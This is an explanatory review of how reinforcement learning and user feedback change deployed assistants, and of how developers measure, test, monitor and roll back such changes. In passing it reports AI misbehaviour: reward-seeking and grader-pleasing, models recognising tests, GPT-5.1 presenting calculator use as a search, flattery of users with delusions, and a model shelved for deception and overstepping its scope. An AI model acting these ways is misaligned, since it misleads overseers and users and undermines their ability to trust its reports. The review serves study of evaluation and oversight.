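These cases show that behaviour can spread, but a developer would like to predict which behaviour will. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for this question, called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Teun van der Weij and researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research tested it on several training set-ups and models.

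Its main prediction is that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, where an environment is a type of task and the way developers score it. One such strategy is to work out what earns a reward and do that, whatever the task.

An invented example shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 practice attempts, split evenly across environments. In each environment, the model could use a trick that works only there, or a general strategy of guessing what the grader will reward. With ten environments, training can reinforce each trick in at most 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 environments, it can reinforce each trick in at most ten attempts, but it can still reinforce the general strategy in all 10,000. The general strategy could therefore become more common than the tricks even if it was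 rare at first, but only if what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very unlikely and still dominate after training if the environments were varied enough. For it to still dominate, each tenfold drop in its starting probability required multiplying the variety of the environments by about the same factor.

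Commercial training is already very varied. Lambert estimates that current reinforcement learning uses about a million environments. Feedback from a popular assistant's users would add more variety, since people ask it about everything from taxes to breakups. If the prediction holds for such feedback, a general habit of guessing what each person will reward could do better than any trick suited to one topic.

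The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. OpenAI's o3 increasingly sided with its grader during training, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model. A framework for why traits spread still has to explain why the same trait spreads in one model and not in another.

### How far ahead can developers see?

Developers can forecast a model's performance more easily than the habits it will acquire. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Yuchen et al.) found that the most important weight changes in 13 language models followed a nearly straight path during training. Extending that path from an early part of a run sped up training by up to 2.5 times and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. Meta's forecast of heart reactions was also accurate, but it gave no indication of the model's goodbyes.

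Small differences in a training run can also lead to very different behaviour. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small Qwen model 60 times on the same questions in the same order. The runs differed only in their random numbers and in which of two prompts asked for a score. Some of the models claimed to have human-like feelings, some professed love for the universe, and others produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. In this toy project, the model chose its own rewards without a fixed standard, so training on user feedback should vary less. But it shows that knowing the starting model and the questions may not be enough to predict the result.

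Knowing what to measure is also difficult. A developer tracking only the word "goblin" would have missed the trolls and pigeons, because training had strengthened a broader tendency to mention creatures. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that researchers need better language for describing models, based on what training changes. A thumbs-up for a joke could strengthen joking, informality or agreement with the user, and each would spread to different conversations.

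For now, developers mostly find out how a reward has changed a model by testing it after training. Once they know which habit to look for, they can track it through training and often trace it to a particular reward, as OpenAI eventually did. Predicting the habits of a model that does not yet exist is much harder. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) makes tests of current models the organisation's second priority, behind research into how training shapes future models, because such tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

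## Do assistants that learn from feedback become more or less predictable?

Training on preferences tends to make a model's answers to the same question more alike. It also produces new versions, and each one can change answers that users relied on. It is less clear whether this training helps users foresee mistakes, and the main studies of that question used models from 2024 or earlier. Assistants also change for reasons unrelated to feedback, so a user who notices a difference usually can't tell whether the company has retrained the model.

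### Answers become more alike

A setting called the temperature, T, controls how much chance affects which token a model picks. If the model gives token i a score of z_i, then

chance of token i = e^(z_i / T) ÷ (the sum of e^(z_j / T) over every possible token j).

Suppose a model has only two tokens to choose from, with scores of 2 and 1. It picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% of the time at 0.5, and always at 0. A company can therefore make an assistant more repeatable without any training by lowering the temperature. Training can have a similar effect by changing the scores.

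Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how training changed the variety of answers from a version of Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights, whose developers had released checkpoints from every stage. Thirteen checkpoints each wrote 16 answers to every prompt at the same temperature, in 15 tasks that ranged from maths to story writing. The researchers used embeddings to measure how much the answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, where 0 means no difference. The model scored 0.32 before post-training, and two finished versions scored 0.12 and 0.11.

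The next table shows how much of the original variety each stage removed or restored, in percentage points.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitating example answers | Training on preferences (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before it answers | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, which skips the first two stages | None | None | −7 | 93% |

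Think lost most of its variety in the first stage of training, when it imitated answers from only two other models. Instruct began as a copy of Think from the end of that stage and regained some variety by training on examples from more sources. Preference training then removed a lot of variety from Instruct but little from Think. So how much variety a model loses depends on the training data as well as the method.

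None of these preferences came from users. The developers used AI models to generate the pairs of answers or to judge them. However, earlier studies of human feedback found similar results. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) cites several in which preference training reduced variety, and one in which it amplified the most common preferences, as the formula from Shapira and colleagues would predict. The narrowing is not inevitable, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' answers are more varied than the examples they should match.

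Answers can also become more alike in meaning while their wording becomes more varied. When the Olmo models wrote stories, post-training raised Think's score for varied wording from 0.23 to 0.80 but lowered its score for varied meaning from 0.54 to 0.20. Sixteen stories from the original model amounted to about seven distinct ones, while sixteen from the finished models amounted to fewer than three. A user who asked twice would rarely see the same sentences but might well get much the same story. An AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the original's more than 97% of the time.

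Some of the lost variety was mistakes. On a test of school maths problems, the original model was right in 56% of its attempts and Think in 93%, so Think gave the same answer more often partly because it was correct more often. Karouzos and his co-authors therefore measured variety again among correct answers only. On one programming test, 38% of the loss remained, so training had mostly removed wrong answers. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, 83% remained, so training had mostly removed acceptable alternatives.

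Answers with similar embeddings can still disagree. On questions about contested values, the embeddings of Think's answers had become much more alike, but in a separate check the answers still contradicted each other on balance. The researchers could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a range of views or inconsistency.

A commercial model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of 0. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent GPT-4o-mini the same prompts 20 or 30 times at this setting. The number of different answers averaged 24% of the number of runs, or about seven in 30, and rose to 57% when the prompts varied slightly in wording. These figures are rough because the study was small, had some inconsistent technical details, and counted any change of wording as a different answer.

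Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, explain why this happens. A provider processes many customers' requests together and spreads them across different chips, which slightly changes the scores a model calculates. If two tokens have almost the same score, this can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterward may be different.

### Can users foresee mistakes?

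An assistant can give the same answer every time and still make mistakes where nobody expects them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people form these expectations. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task. For most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. When it did, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to learn to predict them.

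These expectations matter because users decide what to ask. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with easier problems too. If the user asks it 100 questions of each of the three kinds, it gets 200 out of 300 right. The first model, which the user trusts only with arithmetic, gets 100 out of 100.

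Something similar happened with real models. Larger models did better on the questions people would choose to give them when mistakes did little harm. But when mistakes were more harmful, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse, because people became overconfident in them after seeing a few answers.

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites two findings from 2024. Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a model's success on hard questions did not guarantee success on easy ones in the same subject, and that people's predictions became less reliable as models became more capable. Nicholas Carlini found that people predicted GPT-4's performance only slightly better than chance.

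The 2024 results can't show how well people predict today's assistants, because models have improved a great deal since then. A user who expects every answer to be right will be correct more often as models improve, but may be no better at spotting the wrong answers.

Newer models still respond to details that few users would expect to matter. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on moral dilemmas, phrasing the same question in many ways. A model that approves of an action should answer "yes" when asked whether it approves and "no" when asked whether it opposes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to answer "no" to both when it did not reason first. It scored −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means the phrasing makes no difference. Letting it reason reduced the effect by about 0.70.

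Every combination of model and reasoning setting that Huang tested had at least one bias of this general kind, and the newest models were not consistently better. But when the models explained their decisions in their own words, those decisions closely matched their numerical ratings of the same actions. A user who wants to know where an assistant stands on a moral question is therefore better off asking for an open answer than a yes or no.

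Software can also help users foresee mistakes. PredictaBoard tests programs called assessors, which estimate a model's chance of answering a question correctly before it answers. An assessor can't see the answer, so a persuasive wrong answer can't fool it. One way to score an assessor is to square the difference between its estimate and the result, which counts as 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the assessor gives the model a 90% chance, the squared error is 0.01 when the model is right and 0.81 when it is wrong.

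The benchmark's main measure combines the quality of these estimates with the model's accuracy, because otherwise a model that always failed would score perfectly. It sets a tolerable error rate, such as 5%, and calculates how many questions the model could answer within that limit if it skipped those the assessor rated risky. In one illustration, a model that is right 66% of the time scores worse than one that is right 50% of the time, because the assessor's average error is 0.132 for the first model and 0.029 for the second.

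Feedback training can make an assistant's mistakes harder to predict in two ways. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite research in which RLHF made a model's own signals of uncertainty less useful for predicting its mistakes. Assessors also usually learn from records of a particular model's successes and failures, and those records, like a user's own experience with the model, become less useful when the company updates it.

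### The same name, two months apart

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew wide attention to changes in deployed models by comparing the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found large changes in both models on several tasks. However, OpenAI had openly released these as different versions, so the results did not show that a model had changed without notice.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found that an assistant's behaviour changed while its name stayed the same. They used 14 scenarios from the SpiralBench benchmark, in which another model plays a user with conspiracy theories, manic ideas or pseudoscientific beliefs. After each of the assistant's 20 replies, graders recorded helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or recommending outside help, and harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

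When SpiralBench's creator tested ChatGPT-5 through OpenAI's programming interface in August 2025, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour. When Kirgis and his co-authors repeated the test in early October, helpful behaviour was more common by a similar margin. A difference in procedure is unlikely to explain the change, because both teams used the same scenarios and automated grader, and the results for ChatGPT-4o stayed about the same between the two tests.

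The model was named gpt-5-chat-latest. OpenAI can point a name like this to newer versions, so customers who used it should have expected updates. But they couldn't tell from the name when or how the model had changed. The change was an improvement, yet anyone relying on the August results in October would have been badly wrong about how ChatGPT-5 treated vulnerable users.

The study can't show what caused the reversal. OpenAI may have retrained the model, partly in response to complaints, or changed something else.

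Kirgis and colleagues also found that the same model could behave differently depending on how people reached it. In October, ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the programming interface as on the ChatGPT website, and it recommended outside help far less often. OpenAI had described the two as using the same model. The website can add a system prompt and safety filters, and it can route each request to one of several models. For example, OpenAI sends some sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer.

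### Changes under a fixed version

Developers who want to avoid surprises often build on a model version that the company promises not to change. Huang tested one of these, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in June 2026 and again in August. Anthropic's documentation says the company does not update the weights or configuration of such a version, but that the software that handles requests, including the router and safety filters, may cause "minor differences."

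Only some of the model's behaviour changed between June and August. With reasoning set to low, it reasoned before 59% of its answers in June and none in August. With reasoning switched off, the effect of the order in which Huang listed the options fell by about half, from 0.176 to 0.091, while the effect of whether the question asked about approval or opposition stayed at 0.273. The model had also begun to refuse two dilemmas about animals.

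If Anthropic's documentation is accurate, feedback training did not cause these changes, because the weights stayed the same. The new refusals suggest a safety filter, and the missing reasoning suggests a change in the software that controls when the model reasons. Huang could not confirm either explanation. The estimate that the order effect halved is imprecise because it comes from only 11 groups of matched questions, though two larger comparisons found similar drops.

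Chauvin and colleagues looked for such changes on a much larger scale. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services from ten providers and asked for one token in reply. They also requested log probabilities, the logarithms of the chances the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These vary slightly from hour to hour, so the researchers compared the average over 24 requests with the average over the next 24. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Monitoring a model this way would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

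The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per service per year. Thirty-four affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company hosting someone else's open model has little reason to retrain it on its own customers' feedback without saying so, so most of these changes probably came from new software, different chips, or storing the weights less precisely to save money. One provider, Nebius AI, told the researchers that it makes changes regularly but would not discuss them.

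The researchers detected no changes in OpenAI's 19 services, though they would have expected about six at the average rate. So a fixed version can be quite stable, at least in its first token, which is all this test measures. The host matters too, because they did detect a change in GPT-4o running on Microsoft's Azure.

The method works only with services that return log probabilities, as 23% of those the researchers could reach through a popular gateway did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the responses. It first finds prompts for which small changes in a model strongly affect the response, then monitors the responses to those prompts. Its developers tried it on 131 services.

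None of these methods can show why a service changed, so blaming the model may be premature. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used a fixed version of GPT-4o as a judge. An effect that was strong in all eight runs in May 2026 was absent from all eight in June, and Liu concluded that OpenAI had silently updated the model. But both sets of requests went through a reseller, and when Liu repeated the test through a different service on June 27, the effect returned. OpenAI may have made a change and reversed it, but the reseller might equally have altered the requests or supplied another model.

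### An update tested on 1,000 questions

The most obvious way to measure drift is to ask two versions the same questions and count the differences. *RADE* (2026) expresses this as

D = the share of requests for which the old and new versions produce different outcomes.

An outcome might be that the assistant answers, refuses, passes the request to a person or approves an action. This definition doesn't cover changes within an answer, so a tester also needs to check whether the answers are correct.

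Suppose a company tests an update on 1,000 questions. The old version gets 800 right and the new one gets 840.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| **Old version wrong** | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| **Total** | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rose by four percentage points, but the new version gets 60 questions wrong that the old one got right, or 7.5% of the old version's correct answers. D counts changes in either direction, so it is 160 out of 1,000, or 16%. The true amount of change could be higher, because the two versions may have given different wrong answers to the 100 questions they both got wrong.

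Some of these differences would have appeared without an update. Suppose the company runs the old version twice, a comparison called a null test, and 50 questions switch between right and wrong. If accuracy was about the same both times, roughly 25 of the 50 went from right to wrong. So random variation might explain about 25 of the 60 answers that seemed to break. The update probably broke about 35 of them, or 4.4% of the old version's correct answers. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the new version varies as much as the old one and that random and lasting changes affect different questions.

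Without a null test, which measures how much a single version's answers vary by chance, researchers can easily mistake chance for drift. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and one that failed a test the next. The paper suggests that the provider silently changed its systems. But a model that words its answers partly at random could easily produce one good function and one flawed one, so a single failure is weak evidence of a change. Chen, Zaharia and Zou ran a null test in 2023, and the versions they tested gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions.

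In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) made the null test a standard part of measuring drift. He had 40 combinations of model and settings answer the same questions twice and compared how often each gave a safe, cooperative answer in each run. On questions about whether a model would seek more resources or power than it needed, the two runs typically differed by about three percentage points. Two of the 40 differences were large enough to look like real changes, which is the number expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

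Kaplan also calculated the smallest change his test could reliably detect. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, that was about three points for a model whose answers varied little and between 6.5 and 11 points for models whose answers varied more. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions.

Small changes can add up unnoticed. Suppose a company releases 20 updates, and each makes an assistant one percentage point less likely to refuse a harmful request. A test that can only detect changes of three points or more would usually miss each drop, but comparing the first version with the last would reveal a drop of 20 points. A company that updates its model every few hours, as Cursor did, could make that many changes in less than a week.

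An average score can hide even a large change in one kind of behaviour. In Kaplan's preliminary tests of seven kinds of behaviour, harmful training clearly shifted two but left the overall score about the same. OpenAI's test scores also did not show that its models had begun to mention goblins.

### Reasoning can hide a change

To find out whether his test could detect drift he knew was there, Kaplan trained copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions, with the share of subtly harmful advice ranging from none to all. He then asked the copies about topics unrelated to medicine. The next table shows how much less often they gave the safe answer to questions about seeking resources or power than the copy trained only on good advice.

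| Harmful share of the training data | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points |
| 90% | −8.7 points | −36.1 points |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful advice gave answers indistinguishable from those of the model trained on good advice. With reasoning off, the same model gave the safe answer 30 percentage points less often. Measurements of the model's internal activity also rose steadily with the share of harmful advice. Training had changed the model, but reasoning kept most of the change from affecting its answers.

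The reasoning was about as well behaved as the answers, so it did not appear to be a cover for bad intentions. A few hundred tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the change. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text seemed to hide about half as much as real reasoning did, though Kaplan is less certain of that figure.

This matters because companies and customers often shorten reasoning or switch it off to save time and money. A model could pass its safety tests with reasoning on and then behave worse for customers who use a faster setting. Huang's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 show that the amount of reasoning can fall even when a customer changes nothing. There is no evidence that this drop exposed a hidden problem in Claude, but it could in a model that had one.

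Kaplan's experiment used small models and deliberately harmful training data, which is quite different from ordinary user feedback. It shows that reasoning can hide a change in a model, but it doesn't show that feedback training usually causes such a change.

### Reliable for whom?

The figures for the update on 1,000 questions describe an average over the test, and no user asks exactly that mix of questions. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that reliability depends on who uses an assistant and for what. The argument comes from traditional software engineering, which defines reliability as the chance that a system will do what its users require, without failure, under stated conditions. In the simplest case,

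chance of failure = the sum, over all possible requests, of (how often this user makes the request) × (1 if the assistant fails at it, 0 if it succeeds).

Two people using the same assistant can face very different chances of failure. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 questions are about contracts and 800 are about programming, and most of the newly wrong answers are about contracts. Someone who asks about contracts is then more likely to get a newly wrong answer than someone who asks about programming.

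| Topic | Questions | Right before the update | Right after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 200 | 160 (80%) | 120 (60%) |
| Programming | 800 | 640 (80%) | 720 (90%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 840 (84%) |

The failure rate falls from 20% to 10% for someone who asks only about programming and rises from 20% to 40% for someone who asks only about contracts. For a user who divides their questions equally between the two, it rises to 25%, so the update makes the assistant worse for them even though the overall score improved.

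For the same reason, the number of faults a company has fixed is a poor measure of reliability. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent about one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

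Users also differ in what they count as a failure. Everyone counts a wrong date as a mistake, but one person may want a blunt answer that another finds unacceptable. With memory switched on, the assistant may also give two users different answers to the same question, as with Ruth's and Daniel's plans for Singapore. And if a model misleads only the 2% of users who reward it for doing so, as in the Williams experiment, an average over all users will look excellent but barely reflect what happens to the people at risk.

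Zhao offers a research plan but no new data, and parts of the plan would be difficult to carry out. A company would have to estimate what different groups of users ask, decide what counts as a failure for each group, and account for how one turn in a conversation affects the next. Zhao also wants anyone making a claim about reliability to specify which version it applies to and which changes would require a new assessment. For a product like Composer in early 2026, that could have meant reconsidering the evidence every five hours.

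## How can changes driven by feedback be tested, limited and undone?

A company can test an update before release, give it to a few users first, monitor it afterwards and restore the old version if something goes wrong. Each check misses some faults, and restoring the old version does not undo everything the new one did.

### One update, four chances to catch a fault

Suppose a company has trained a candidate version of its assistant on a month of user feedback, including many complaints about long answers. People like its shorter summaries of rental contracts, but these often leave out the notice period, which a tenant needs to know before moving out. The company has four chances to find this fault.

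| Check | How it could catch the fault | How it could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed regression tests, which put the same questions to every version | One question asks for a contract summary, and a correct answer must include the notice period | Nobody thought to write such a question |
| Fresh tests, which use recent conversations | Reviewers compare the old and new summaries of real contracts | Reviewers look only for dishonest or harmful answers |
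| Staged rollout, which starts with a small share of users | Many users ask a follow-up question about notice | Users give the short summaries a thumbs-up |
| Monitoring after the full release | Users complain about missed deadlines | Tenants discover the problem months later and do not report it |

Fixed tests are good at showing that an old fault has returned, because the questions stay the same. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) presents them as a way to measure known risks. The company's fixed tests did not detect the flattery in April 2025 or the goblins later that year, because no test covered either one.

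Models can also recognise many fixed tests. When OpenAI asked GPT‑5.2 to label conversations as tests or real use, the model labelled standard tests, such as the coding benchmark SWE-Bench, as tests almost 100% of the time. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will get a misleadingly good score.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test that avoids much of this problem. Software takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to be used to improve models, and removes identifying details. It then deletes the old model's last reply and has the candidate model write a new one. Automated graders count known faults in the new replies and search for new kinds. GPT‑5.2 classified 5.1% of these replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

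OpenAI studied about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT‑5.4, it recorded predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before the release, then compared them with what happened. It made similar comparisons for earlier models after the fact. The median error across all these comparisons was a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were much larger. If a bad behaviour occurred in 10 of every 100,000 messages, a typical estimate would be about 7 or 15.

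When the rate of a fault changed substantially, the replays predicted the direction and size of the change better than OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. OpenAI found in hindsight that the replays would also have revealed a trick in GPT‑5.1, which used a web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search.

Rare faults are harder. If a fault occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

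1 − (1 − p)^n.

A test of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a fault that occurs once in ten million. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30 million conversations. Yet an assistant that held a billion conversations a day would produce the fault about 100 times daily. For faults this rare, OpenAI still relies on tests that deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

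The replay also covers only one reply, and the old model wrote the assistant's side of the conversation up to that point. It therefore seems poorly suited to detecting whether a model gradually makes someone dependent on it. It also can't show how people will respond to the new answers, including whether they will ask different questions. OpenAI found that this last problem caused less error than imperfect copies of the product, such as web searches that returned different results from the originals.

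Agents are harder to simulate because replaying their work could change real files. For coding agents, OpenAI had a second model imitate the results of each tool, using a copy of the code and records of earlier results. A program that tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones did little better than chance. Testers outside OpenAI can replay public conversations from WildChat, but the results were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data.

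### Releasing to a few people first

A staged rollout limits how many people a bad update can harm. Suppose 1% of users get the update and hold 100,000 conversations with it each day. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations will appear about 100 times on the first day, but one that occurs once in a million will take about ten days to appear.

Releasing an update to some users first can reveal faults that testers missed, because real users do things no tester imagined. But it catches only the faults that show up in what the company measures. OpenAI tried its flattering update on some users before the full release and saw votes and usage improve. For an update trained on votes, the company needs at least one measure that was not part of the reward, such as a reviewer's check that contract summaries contain the essential terms.

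Developers can keep monitoring an update after releasing it to everyone, when rare faults finally become visible, but by then people are relying on it. Anthropic took weeks to trace complaints about Claude Code to three causes.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Restoring a checkpoint is simple because a checkpoint is a saved file of the model's weights. The company loads the old weights onto its servers and sends requests to them, as OpenAI did in about a day in April 2025.

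Undoing a change is harder if the company has already trained another model on the faulty version's answers. Suppose version A is sound, version B picks up a bad habit, and the company uses some of B's answers as examples for version C, so C may learn the habit too. The company can go back two versions to A, but that leaves C's weights unchanged. To keep using C, it can remove B's answers from the data and train C again. Training C further or adding an instruction to its prompt may only suppress the habit.

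OpenAI faced this problem with GPT‑5.5, which was already in training when staff found the source of the goblins. They could search the data for the word "goblin", but that would not work for a flattering tone. A company that records which checkpoint wrote each training example can remove all of the faulty version's answers without having to recognise the fault in each one.

Ratings can also prolong a problem after the company restores the old model. If the bad version persuaded some users to prefer its answers, their later ratings will reflect that preference. Any notes the bad version saved in the assistant's memory about users will remain too, unless the company or the users delete them.

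Keeping temporary information out of the weights can limit these problems. *RADE* points out that an assistant may need to remember a preference tomorrow and follow a new policy next week while keeping abilities that testers checked last month. Changing the weights for each new preference or policy risks damaging those abilities. A company can instead store its returns policy in a document with a date and version number, and replace the document when the policy changes.

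### Thirty-four versions a week

A company that released an update every five hours, as Cursor could in March 2026, would produce up to 34 versions a week. One person reviewing 200 conversations at two minutes each would need nearly seven hours, so the next version would be out before the review was finished. OpenAI took about three days to decide to withdraw its flattering update. In that time, a company updating every five hours could release 14 more versions, each trained on reactions to the one before.

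Automated tests can keep pace with frequent model updates, but people still have to check that the tests measure the right things. In April 2025, when OpenAI revised its rules for severe risks, it said it had built automated evaluations for more frequent model improvements and would continue slower "deep dives" by experts.

Instead of reviewing every version, staff could also review the reward formula and the limits that stop a release. If they later found a fault, they could locate its origin by testing the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contained the change, and so on. With 34 saved versions, this would take at most six tests. But it works only if the company keeps every version and the fault appears clearly in one version and persists in later ones. It would not work for a habit that grows slightly in every version, because no single version introduced it.

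### Businesses that build on a model

A business that uses another company's model can often pin it, which means requesting a fixed, dated version. Pinning prevents most but not all surprises. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether an audit of a pinned model still described it a year later.

Facchini had models decide how much to invest in a startup, changing only the founder's name and university. In September 2025, GPT‑4.1 gave founders from elite universities an average of €16,950 more than others. A year later, the same dated version gave them €12,966 more in response to identical prompts, and it no longer favoured founders with French names over those with white American names.

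No single change was conclusive under the strictest analysis, but the overall pattern changed more than chance would easily explain. The study can't identify the cause, and its 2025 records don't include the provider's label for the model that answered. Chauvin and colleagues found no changes in OpenAI's services, but their test was much narrower and covered a much shorter time.

Replacing a model can change a bias in ways that make an old test misleading. Among founders who received money, an older DeepSeek model gave those from elite universities €30,435 more than the others. With its successor, that difference fell to €9,403, but the gap in how often the two groups received any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. A company that tested only the amounts would have concluded that the new model was fairer.

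The provider also decides how long a pinned version stays available. OpenAI promises in its documentation to give six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, with exceptions for safety or legal reasons, but it gave GPT‑4.1's users three months. Mistral also promised six months' notice for one model and gave three. None of the standard contracts Facchini examined guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same. By contrast, New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

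*Test Before You Deploy* proposes that a business write down what it needs from a model and test each new version against those requirements before switching. The paper calls the requirements "production contracts" and the point where the business decides whether to switch a "compatibility gate". For an assistant that writes code, the business might require more than 95% of database functions to pass their tests, every data file to have the right format, and no security violations. It would score each category separately, because a combined score could hide formatting errors if the code improved.

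In a small trial, researchers tested 25 prompts by hand on seven Claude models. Database and login code stayed fairly stable, while tasks with strict formats changed more. One model wrote JavaScript when the task required Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. The researchers chose their pass marks by intuition.

Pass marks need to allow for random variation in a model's output. Suppose a model produces the right format 99.9% of the time. Its chance of getting 200 files in a row right is 0.999^200, or about 82%. A test that requires a perfect score would therefore fail this model about 18% of the time even if nothing had changed. A business could run each test several times, or have its software reject a badly formatted file and ask for another.

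A gate gives a business a choice only while the old version is available. If the provider changes something behind a pinned name, the business can detect the change, switch to another model or adjust its prompts, but it can't keep the old behaviour. It should therefore record the model's name, the date and the exact prompts for every test. Facchini also recommends logging which model answered each request, and testing again after any redirect or retirement notice.

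### What users can do about memory

Users can correct or delete notes, put lasting requirements in custom instructions, and compare answers with and without personalisation. They can also keep a dated copy of the memory summary, along with a few questions whose answers matter to them. Asking those questions again after an update may show that old expectations no longer hold, though it won't show what caused a difference. Deleting a note does not change a model that has already learned from it, so users who don't want to contribute to training have to opt out beforehand.

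### When behaviour stops a release

OpenAI promised in 2025 to consider blocking releases over a model's behaviour, and in September 2026 it blocked one. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed it would not release GPT‑6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than the previous one on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting its own actions.

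Earlier that summer, OpenAI had slowed the release of an Astra model because of its capabilities. TechSpot reports that the company considered the model's cybersecurity abilities "critical". GPT‑6.1 Astra failed because of its behavior, even though OpenAI had described the Astra model as state of the art in several kinds of work. GPT‑6.2 Astra followed in November.

The decision shows that bad behaviour can now stop a major commercial release, but not that flattery would. Deception and ignoring limits are more obviously dangerous in an agent that acts on a user's behalf, and neither report links the problem to user feedback. OpenAI also set the standard and judged the result itself.

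OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with alignment tests and close monitoring of behaviour at the internal stage. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models without internet access, and staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. Stopping the output interrupts misbehaviour but doesn't remove a habit the model has learned.

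In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases, like those used in aviation, an aspiration. If a product learns continuously from its users, training never finishes, so this documentation would have to cover a range of future changes instead of one finished model.

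### Approving changes in advance

American law allows regulators to approve some changes to medical devices in advance. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

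The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a manufacturer's plan for changing a device have three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second, called the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes might affect one another. The plan also has to specify whether a change will apply to every device or adapt devices to particular hospitals or patients. This is much like the difference between updating an AI assistant's model for everyone and adapting the assistant to each user.

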